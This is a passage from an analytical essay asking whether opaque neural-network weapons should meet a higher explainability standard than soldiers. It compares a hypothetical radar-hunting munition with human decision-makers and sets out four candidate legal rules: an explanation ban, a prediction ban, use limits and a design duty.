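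People may ask more of machines because they overestimate how well they understand one another. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues explain the public's worry about algorithms this way. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, and few people seem to mind.

### What people know about their own reasons

The evidence that people's stated reasons are unreliable goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, volunteers received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then had to do the task again. The experimenters told some of them that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond curiosity for repeating the task. The second group learned faster and showed weaker physical reactions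 to the shocks, as if they had convinced themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain.

In another experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. It never sped up when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound wasn't their heartbeat, but when asked how frightened of snakes they were, they did not report less fear. In a third experiment, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion often moved towards the essay's view. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

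Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. The sergeant would probably say that he saw an antenna, because that is what radars have, even if the levelled ground was what convinced him. His explanation would have the same weakness as an attribution map that looks sensible but isn't faithful.

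Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

In newer experiments, people have also described the reasons for their choices more accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked volunteers to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and nearby traffic. The volunteers then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 in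 one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films it was 0.57. Many volunteers had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these volunteers lowered the figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to observers and offered them money for working out the reasons. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests those people knew something about their own thinking that their behaviour didn't reveal.

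Recognising a radar through binoculars is mostly perception, whereas renting a home is a slow choice between listed features. The two sides agree about perception. Nisbett and Wilson thought it absurd to ask someone how far he had relied on converging lines to judge a distance, and Morris and colleagues accept that people can't report the brain's early visual processing. The second step of the argument is therefore sound for the part of the sergeant's job that the munition's network would take over. It is much weaker for a decision the network doesn't make, whether to fire at a real radar with drillers 200 metres away, because there the sergeant weighs a few things he could name.

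### A defence of the double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply to Zerilli and colleagues in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that people should ask more of algorithms in at least two kinds of case. The first is a malfunction. On Lion Air Flight 610, software that controlled the angle of a Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. An everyday explanation is that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing. This is accurate but doesn't help anyone prevent another crash. For that, they need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed.

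Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations in terms of design can matter for people too. For example, a neurological disorder explains some patients' involuntary swearing better than any intention does. But engineers can usually examine and change a program more easily than anyone can a brain, so people bear more responsibility for what a program does. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore hold programs to a higher standard of explainability by default, though the loss of a powerful but opaque algorithm might outweigh it.

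The munition example partly supports them. A finding that the engineers trained it on radars parked on levelled ground would be useful, but a finding that "it believed the rig was a radar" would not. However, the engineers of the Boeing software chose to rely on one sensor, and another engineer could find that choice in the design. The munition's engineers chose the training pictures, the threshold and the trials, but not the weights. The crash is therefore a good reason to require records of design choices and an independent check of them, but a weaker reason to require someone to explain the scores.

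Their second kind of case is closer to the munition. They imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, in which one of the deciding features is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Real networks generally build their features from simpler sums, but the same point applies to them. No ordinary word corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can translate it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". If the network relies on such features, the everyday explanation that Zerilli and colleagues want does not exist. Methods such as attribution maps might supply an approximation, but nobody could be sure it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to fall back on explaining the design of such a network, and so must hold the network to a higher standard than a person.

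That conclusion doesn't help the commander much. The most complete description of the network's design is its list of weights, in which the lawyer's staff found nothing useful. If a network has no reasons that people can put into words, strictly requiring such reasons amounts to a ban, which would still need a justification. Günther and Kasirzadeh also understate what experiments can show. Engineers who put flat panels and masts on the same truck can learn which of them the munition attacks, even if they never name the feature inside the network that responds.

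### Questioning, correcting and punishing a soldier

Before the sergeant fires, an officer on the radio can ask him what he sees. If he answers "a truck with a panel on top and four men with a hose", the officer can tell him to wait. His answer may be a poor account of how his brain recognised a radar, but it gives the officer facts about the truck. Nobody gets the chance to check the target and stop the attack with the autonomous version, whereas the advisory version shows the operator a picture, which is probably better than the sergeant's description. This is a reason to give a person both a view of the target and time to stop the attack.

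Asking for a reason can also give false reassurance, because people may accept an empty one. Zerilli and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They admit that a photocopier queue differs from a formal committee, and it differs even more from a battlefield. Still, an officer who hears "I'm firing because it's a radar" should notice that the reason tells him nothing new.

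After a mistaken attack, the munition is in some ways easier to examine than the sergeant. Investigators can replay its attack without the panel, but they can't rerun the sergeant's decision. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without pursuing it, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. A force can log everything the munition's camera delivers, while a sergeant could reasonably object to a device that recorded everything he looked at. It therefore seems fair to hold the weapon to a higher standard of record-keeping. The records take little effort to keep and intrude on nobody, as long as the force protects the pictures of the people the camera films.

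The sergeant is far easier to correct. His officer can tell him that drilling crews in this valley use solar panels, and he can apply this the same day, even to a panel mounted in a way nobody mentioned. To correct the munition, engineers need to collect new pictures, retrain the network and repeat the trials, and the new weights may bring new errors. They also need to know that the panel caused the attack, or they might add pictures of masts and leave the fault in place. The comparison with soldiers does support explainability here, though mainly for engineers.

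A court can imprison the sergeant if he fired carelessly, and the threat of punishment may have made him more careful. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray. A machine has no such motives, they argue, so punishment only brings people up to the machine's level. That is a good answer about deterring the munition itself, but punishment also influences the people who build, test and launch weapons. A court can punish an engineer who made up trial results, provided the records show who did it. The campaign group Article 36 sees understanding a technology's inner workings as a way to make people accountable for its use. But a court will often care more about who knew about the solar panels and what they did about it.

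### Assault dogs

Trained animals are a useful test of these replies because armed forces use them even though nobody can interview or court-martial a dog. Wood, who compared opaque weapons to combat dogs, sees a gap in the law on animals that fight, but thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for a dog's mistakes.

Dogs are a permissible means of war even though they can't give reasons, so the inability to answer questions can't by itself make a means of war impermissible. But a handler is usually near enough to call a dog back, and a dog can attack only one person at a time. Both versions of the munition can attack more than one person at a time. The advisory version can be called back while its video link works, but the autonomous version can't be called back at all.

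### Errors that people can foresee

A commander who sends a sergeant to the ridge can guess most of the mistakes the sergeant might make. The sergeant might mistake a drilling rig for a radar in haze at 3 kilometres, and the commander knows this because he might do the same. He would be astonished if the sergeant fired at a market stall because it stood on flattened ground. The munition might do that, and the commander has no similar intuitions about the mistakes it might make.

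In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill uses this kind of difference to reply to Zerilli and colleagues. Hill denies that equal transparency justifies equal treatment, without disputing that AI can be as transparent as people. Hill argues that treatment should depend on whether the hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. People's brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so one person's hidden processes are much like another's. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill adds that if new kinds of people appeared who varied and changed as much as AI does, nobody should entrust decisions to them either, so the standard isn't biased against machines.

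This reply weakens the fourth step more than the others do, because it identifies a relevant difference that remains even if every soldier's account of his own reasons is worthless.

But Hill's description is too generous to soldiers. Hill was writing about AI in general, and some of the argument concerns machines that might destroy humanity, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. "Safe" is a poor description of frightened people with weapons. Exhaustion or a wish for revenge can make a soldier less predictable than a network, whereas the munition won't attack a village to avenge friends its crew lost there the day before.

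Hill calls for more transparency in AI, but the argument supports predictability more directly. Suppose a force kept the same weights for ten years, used them only in one desert, and recorded thousands of attacks. Its commanders would know the munition's behavior about as well as their sergeants', without an explanation for any of its scores. Forces that update their weapons every month can't build up that experience. They need another way to predict how the weapons will behave, and knowing what the network responds to is one of the few available.

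### The same error two hundred times

Sergeants also differ from one another, while every munition in a batch has the same weights. Suppose 200 search areas each contain a rig with a solar panel, and a different sergeant is assigned to each area. If each sergeant has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking the rig in his area for a radar, and their errors are unrelated, two will do so on average. The chance that ten or more make this mistake is about 1 in 25,000.

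Now suppose the network scores all such rigs alike, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this month's weights give them a high score. The average number of mistaken attacks is again two, but it comes from a 1 in 100 chance that all 200 munitions attack a drilling crew.

Zerilli and colleagues discuss a related objection, that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court or a leader who sends an army to war can too, and that the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a human or an algorithm decides. That is a fair answer about numbers, but copying an algorithm adds a different problem because the copies may all make their mistakes in the same hour, before anyone can learn from the first.

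The contrast is less sharp in practice, because armies train soldiers in similar ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to fire early and trust the system, and other crews with the same training might well have done the same. Copying also makes testing more informative. While testing one sergeant reveals little about other sergeants, a trial of one munition is evidence about every munition with the same weights.

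An explanation would prevent the 200 attacks only if it drew attention to the panels before launch. A force can also limit the damage without an explanation, by launching five munitions first, checking what they hit and keeping the ability to ground the rest. Requiring this caution about how many munitions to launch at once would make sense even for a network that engineers believed they understood.

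### Whether a weapon decides anything

In the double-standard argument, the sergeant and the munition are both decision-makers. In a later paper, Wood (2026) assumes that autonomous weapons are not agents and do not make decisions in any meaningful sense, because they only carry out processes. He compares them to a clever thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. If the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The owner controls the thermostat throughout and is the one who failed to think of the colleague.

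If Wood is right, the fourth step compares the wrong things. The commander decides, so the commander needs the reasons. The commander had good reasons for the empty desert valley but not for the valley with an untested drilling rig, where a trial or a well-supported explanation could have supplied them. This reply therefore supports a duty on people to justify each launch, with explainability as one way to meet it.

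The sergeant also has moral agency, which no explanation could replace. If he sees children climbing on a real radar truck, he can hold his fire even though nobody gave him a rule about children. The munition's network has no class for children, so it would score the truck as a radar even if engineers understood every weight. The advisory version would let an operator refuse the attack if the picture were sharp enough to show the children.

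## Explainability as a legal condition: ban, restriction or design duty

The comparison with soldiers gave some reasons to ask more of opaque weapons, but most of them concerned predicting, correcting and recording what a weapon does. A law could require any of these instead of explanations. Existing drafts and policies tend to mix the demands together, so it helps to write them out as four separate rules:

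- An explanation ban: no force may use a weapon unless people can explain why it chose each of its targets.
- A prediction ban: no force may use a weapon unless people can sufficiently understand and predict its effects in the conditions of use.
- Use limits: a force may use an opaque weapon only against objects that are military by their nature, in a bounded area with few civilians, and for a limited time.
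- A design duty: the maker and the force must document the training and trials, log every attack, and give engineers, reviewers, commanders and operators explanations suited to their work.

### Four weapons under the four rules

The two versions of the radar-hunting munition are the obvious weapons to test these on. An old heat-seeking missile is a useful contrast because its logic is fixed. A pilot points it at an aircraft and fires, and its seeker steers towards the strongest heat source in view.

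The other contrast is an interceptor that guards a town. A neural network on a ground computer sorts radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and birds, and launches the interceptor without waiting for a person. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs perhaps half that time to reach it.

Read strictly, the explanation ban would allow the heat-seeking missile and forbid everything else. But the missile can't distinguish a bomber from an airliner, and "it was the hottest thing in view" explains a hit on either. The ban would also keep the interceptor switched off while missiles landed on the town, although nobody could have read an explanation in the 10 seconds available. The advisory munition is less clear-cut, because its maker could argue that the operator chooses the target and can say why. On that argument, the munition would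 pass even if the video were too poor to show anything except the box.

Whether a weapon passes the prediction ban depends on where it is used, as it should. The autonomous munition passes in the empty desert valley but fails once the drilling rig arrives. The interceptor passes over a town with closed airspace but might fail beside an airport. The ban might also have restricted the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado. People could read that system's criteria, so it would have passed the explanation ban, but pilots could not rely on it to spare them. Predictability alone does not make a weapon acceptable, however. A munition that attacks every crane it detects is predictable, and only the ordinary law on distinction forbids sending it to a building site.

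Under the use limits, the autonomous munition could search open desert for 15 minutes at a time. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS has similar limits, and adds that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or that it should destroy or neutralise itself. A 15-minute limit suits a weapon that searches for targets, but an interceptor that waits for them would be useless if it had to switch off that soon, so its limit would have to follow the hours when the airspace is closed.

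The design duty would allow all four weapons if it exempted the missile, which has no memory to store a log. The interceptor would comply most easily, since its computer stays on the ground and survives every engagement. But a force could meet the duty by keeping perfect records and still send a munition into a town.

| Rule | Autonomous munition | Advisory munition | Heat-seeking missile | Interceptor | Catches too much | Catches too little |
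|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation ban | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the operator's reasons count | Allowed | Forbidden | Defences that save lives | Crude weapons with simple logic |
| Prediction ban | Allowed in the tested desert | Allowed there, and elsewhere if the operator can see enough to refuse | Allowed where only enemy aircraft fly | Allowed in closed airspace | Accurate weapons with short test records | Weapons that predictably hit civilian objects |
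| Use limits | Allowed briefly in open desert | Allowed within the same limits | Not covered | Allowed if the time limit suits it | Advisory weapons that an operator could safely use elsewhere | Crude weapons, and risks to the few civilians inside the area |
| Design duty | Allowed with records | Allowed with records | Allowed only by exemption | Allowed with records | Old weapons without a memory | Well-documented weapons in the wrong place |

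### Which weapons a treaty would cover

A treaty's definition could exclude some of these weapons. Delegations in Geneva argued about whether to include existing defensive systems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A United Nations transcript shows that, hours before the group adopted its definition, In den Bosch said on the record that it depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. An interceptor that could shoot down a crewed aircraft therefore probably falls under the definition, even if its owners intend it only to stop missiles.

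In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets, within which the system chooses, from a specific group that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation. "Air-defence radars" is a class. The radar that the commander photographed in the desert valley is arguably a specific target, and a lawyer might claim that a munition sent after it falls outside the definition. But the network would still have to find that radar, and would be just as likely to mistake the drilling rig for it. A rule about opacity should cover any weapon in which a network matches the target, whoever chose that target.

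The adopted definition also left out an earlier requirement that a weapon's components be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!, Sari explains that the requirement had excluded equipment a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. In a looser network, different sensors may find the target on different days. A ban on unexplainable weapons would be hard to apply to such a network, because nobody could list in advance the systems whose outputs need explaining.

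### Setting a threshold

Explainability has no unit of measurement. A drafter could try to create one by requiring engineers to find, for at least 475 of 500 randomly chosen detections by the munition, a realistic change to the picture that brings the score below 0.85. That is measurable, but a network that recognised radars by the levelled ground might pass on all 500, since replacing the ground would lower the score every time. Because the weapon would still be dangerous even though the explanations were true, the rule would also have to specify which reasons are good enough, such as the antenna.

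Predictability is easier to measure, though a test can't require complete foresight. The ICRC says the user of any autonomous weapon can't determine in advance what it will strike, or exactly when or where, yet the ICRC doesn't want to ban all such weapons. A workable test would measure how often the weapon surprises the people who use it. Independent testers could give officers the munition's one-page statement of limits, show them a few hundred civilian objects, and ask them to mark the ones they consider safe from attack. If the officers marked 300 objects as safe and the munition attacked none of them, the formula for clean trials would put the rate of surprises below 1 per cent.

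Some of the munition's errors don't count as surprises. If the officers read on the page that it attacks one civilian weather radar in five, they won't mark weather radars as safe, and they can keep the munition away from them. States would still have to agree on an acceptable rate of surprises.

Limits on use are already set in square kilometres, minutes and number of attacks, but a limit of 20 square kilometres is the same for desert as for suburb. A better limit would count civilian objects and vary with the weapon's test record. Suppose states accepted a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack on each mission. A force whose trials support an error rate of 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles could then search an area containing 10 of them, while a force whose trials support only 1 in 100 could search an area containing one. Neither would have to prove anything about how its network works internally,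 but a force that wanted to search busier areas would have a good reason to find out what its network responds to, because that knowledge would help it fix faults and choose its trials.

Under the design duty, an auditor can check whether the logs exist and whether the engineers repeated the trials after the last update. An experiment is needed to test whether an explanation suits its user. For an operator's display, the threshold could be based on how the share of wrong boxes that operators reject with the display compares with the share they reject without it.

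### Checking another state's weapons

Türkiye stated for the record in Geneva that nothing in the group's report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Most armed forces would probably take the same position, so a treaty on opaque weapons would have to work without foreign inspection of the weapons' internal workings.

An explanation ban is nearly unworkable because inspectors who watch a munition hit a radar learn nothing about why it did so. The host could let them feed their own pictures into a sealed computer and read the scores, which would be enough for explanation methods that work by covering parts of a picture. But anyone who can run the network thousands of times can also work out how to fool it, so a military would be very reluctant to give a likely enemy that access. The prediction ban has the same problem, because a demonstration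 thorough enough to be convincing would also show an enemy what the munition misses.

Inspectors would also need to know that the weights they tested are the ones in the field. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, could help. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and an inspector can learn practically nothing from the code about what the network recognises. A state could register the code for each version of its weights, and inspectors could compare it with the code from munitions they picked at random. They would have to trust the device that reads the munition's memory, and the state would have to register every update. Even then, if the autonomous and advisory versions differed only in a setting outside the weights file, inspectors could not tell from the code which version a munition was.

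Outsiders can check limits on use much better, at least when a force breaks them. Satellite pictures, wreckage and survivors' accounts can show where a munition struck and what it hit, whatever its software was doing. They don't show the search area the operator set, so a force that kept to the limits would struggle to prove it. A single strike outside the permitted terrain might also be the result of a malfunction rather than a breach.

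Most records under the design duty would be secret, but a force could deposit a hash of each day's logs with a neutral body. An inquiry that later obtained the logs could confirm that nobody had edited them since that day, though not that the force had logged everything. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United States and India made a milder suggestion a week after the group finished, that states exchange information about their own practice. Other governments could then learn whether a ministry has a procedure for repeating trials, but not whether the ministry follows it.

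### Explanations that only look right

A manufacturer that has to supply explanations will supply convincing ones. Under the explanation ban, an attribution map that is bright over the antenna could decide whether the munition is legal to use. Without lying, the engineers could try a dozen methods and several baselines until one produced such a map. The ban might therefore lead to more unfaithful explanations.

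The design duty has the same weakness, but it matters less because a misleading map would not by itself make a weapon legal. Either rule would be much better if it also required each explanation to predict what would happen if something in the scene changed, and required independent testers to check that prediction by making the change, much as the engineers did with the flat panels and the mast.

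Under the prediction ban and the use limits, an unfaithful explanation does harm only if someone accepts it in place of trials. For example, a force might argue that its munition is predictable in snow, where nobody has tested it, because according to the explanation the munition responds only to antennas. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that evidence come from conditions like those of the intended use, or from trials of the explanation itself.

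### Precaution, dignity and accountability

The precautionary argument for a strict rule is that if nobody knows what will set a weapon off, and its mistakes kill people, whoever wants to use it should have to show that it is safe enough. The ICRC argues that AI makes autonomous weapons far less predictable, particularly if it is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. The munition's network is deterministic, so a rule aimed at non-deterministic AI would not cover it, even if it behaved unpredictably in a new landscape.

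Precaution is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the military, but a weaker reason to demand explanations in particular. It also applies to doing without the weapon, since a town that switches off its interceptor runs a serious risk too. The ICRC's position seems closer to the prediction ban. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Gisel, speaking for the organisation in August, said it was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It does want to ban unpredictable ones, which he described as those whose operators can't adequately predict the effects of the force used. He did not mention explanations in that description.

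The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objects on moral grounds to machines that take a life without human control and judgement. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* bases its case for a ban on this idea, which it calls human dignity. It considers the risk to civilians a weaker basis, because engineers might one day fix that problem, and because the argument implies that killing combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are not harmed. It holds that only humans should ever make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

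If that is right, explainability hardly matters. The radar's crew would die by a machine's choice whether or not engineers could say what in the picture led to it. The dignity argument supports requiring a human decision for every lethal attack, or at least the ban on autonomous weapons that target people that Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for. That ban would probably not cover the munition, because it targets trucks, even though they usually have people in them.

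Respect for the dead may include being able to give their families a reason, but a commander can do that for a radar operator's family without knowing anything about the network. The reason that matters to them is that the radar was guiding missiles at aircraft. For the drillers' families, learning that a solar panel raised the score would explain the attack without justifying it.

Accountability is a better reason for a rule about understanding. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key part of such control. An officer who had no way to foresee a mistake has a good excuse, and a law can remove that excuse by requiring the force to provide a way. But "functional understanding" most naturally means knowing what the weapon does and where it fails, which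 is the information on the commander's page. The argument therefore supports the design duty, and the internal investigations that the December draft required after incidents, more than it supports a ban on every unexplained score.

### Sparing civilians with opaque weapons

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, and that such weapons had big humanitarian advantages. It gave no figures, but hypothetical ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose a force has to destroy 100 radars. Unguided rockets would kill an average of 0.2 civilians per radar, a munition with an opaque network 0.05, and one with a more explainable but less accurate network 0.08. A ban on opaque munitions would lead to 15 more civilian deaths if the force went back to rockets, and three more if it bought the explainable munition.

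The figure of 0.05 comes from trials, however. Suppose there is a probability q that the battlefield contains some common object that the opaque network mistakes for a radar, making the death rate 10 times as high. Suppose also that users of the explainable munition know enough about its network to avoid this. The expected number of deaths per radar with the opaque munition is then

0.05(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.05 + 0.45q

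This exceeds the explainable munition's 0.08 once q is above about 7 per cent, but it exceeds the rockets' 0.2 only when q is above 33 per cent. The humanitarian argument could therefore be right when the alternative is rockets and wrong when it is the explainable munition. A force that doesn't know what its network responds to will have difficulty estimating q. A ban would do the most good where a slightly less accurate but explainable weapon is available, and might do harm where the only alternative is much cruder.

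The argument also assumes that the force wants to spare civilians, and the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia suggests that this isn't always so.

### Whether existing law is enough

Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, say existing law is sufficient. This position has some merit, because the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks already applies to all four weapons, including the heat-seeking missile that an explanation ban would allow. The prohibition also needs no definition of opacity, which new technology could soon make outdated. Russia would let each state decide the specific forms of human control, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

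But existing law leaves many questions open. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) is a whole article on what one duty, the duty to verify targets, requires when a weapon selects them. The United States itself told the September meeting that states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when and how to review modified ones. France also listed the review of modified systems among the missing elements, along with the technical details of testing and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

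Most of these gaps concern testing and records, and a design duty could fill them. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is open to combining legally and politically binding parts. States could make the use limits legally binding, since outsiders can see many breaches of them, and put the records, repeated trials and tested explanations in a political commitment. Stop Killer Robots would object, because it wants the duties on review, testing and training to be legally binding too, and under this split a force that skipped its trials would breach only the political commitment. As a compromise, states could include the sliding limit on civilian vehicles in the legally binding text. A force could then fly the munition over the desert without explaining its scores, but could not send it near a motorway until its trials supported a much lower error rate.
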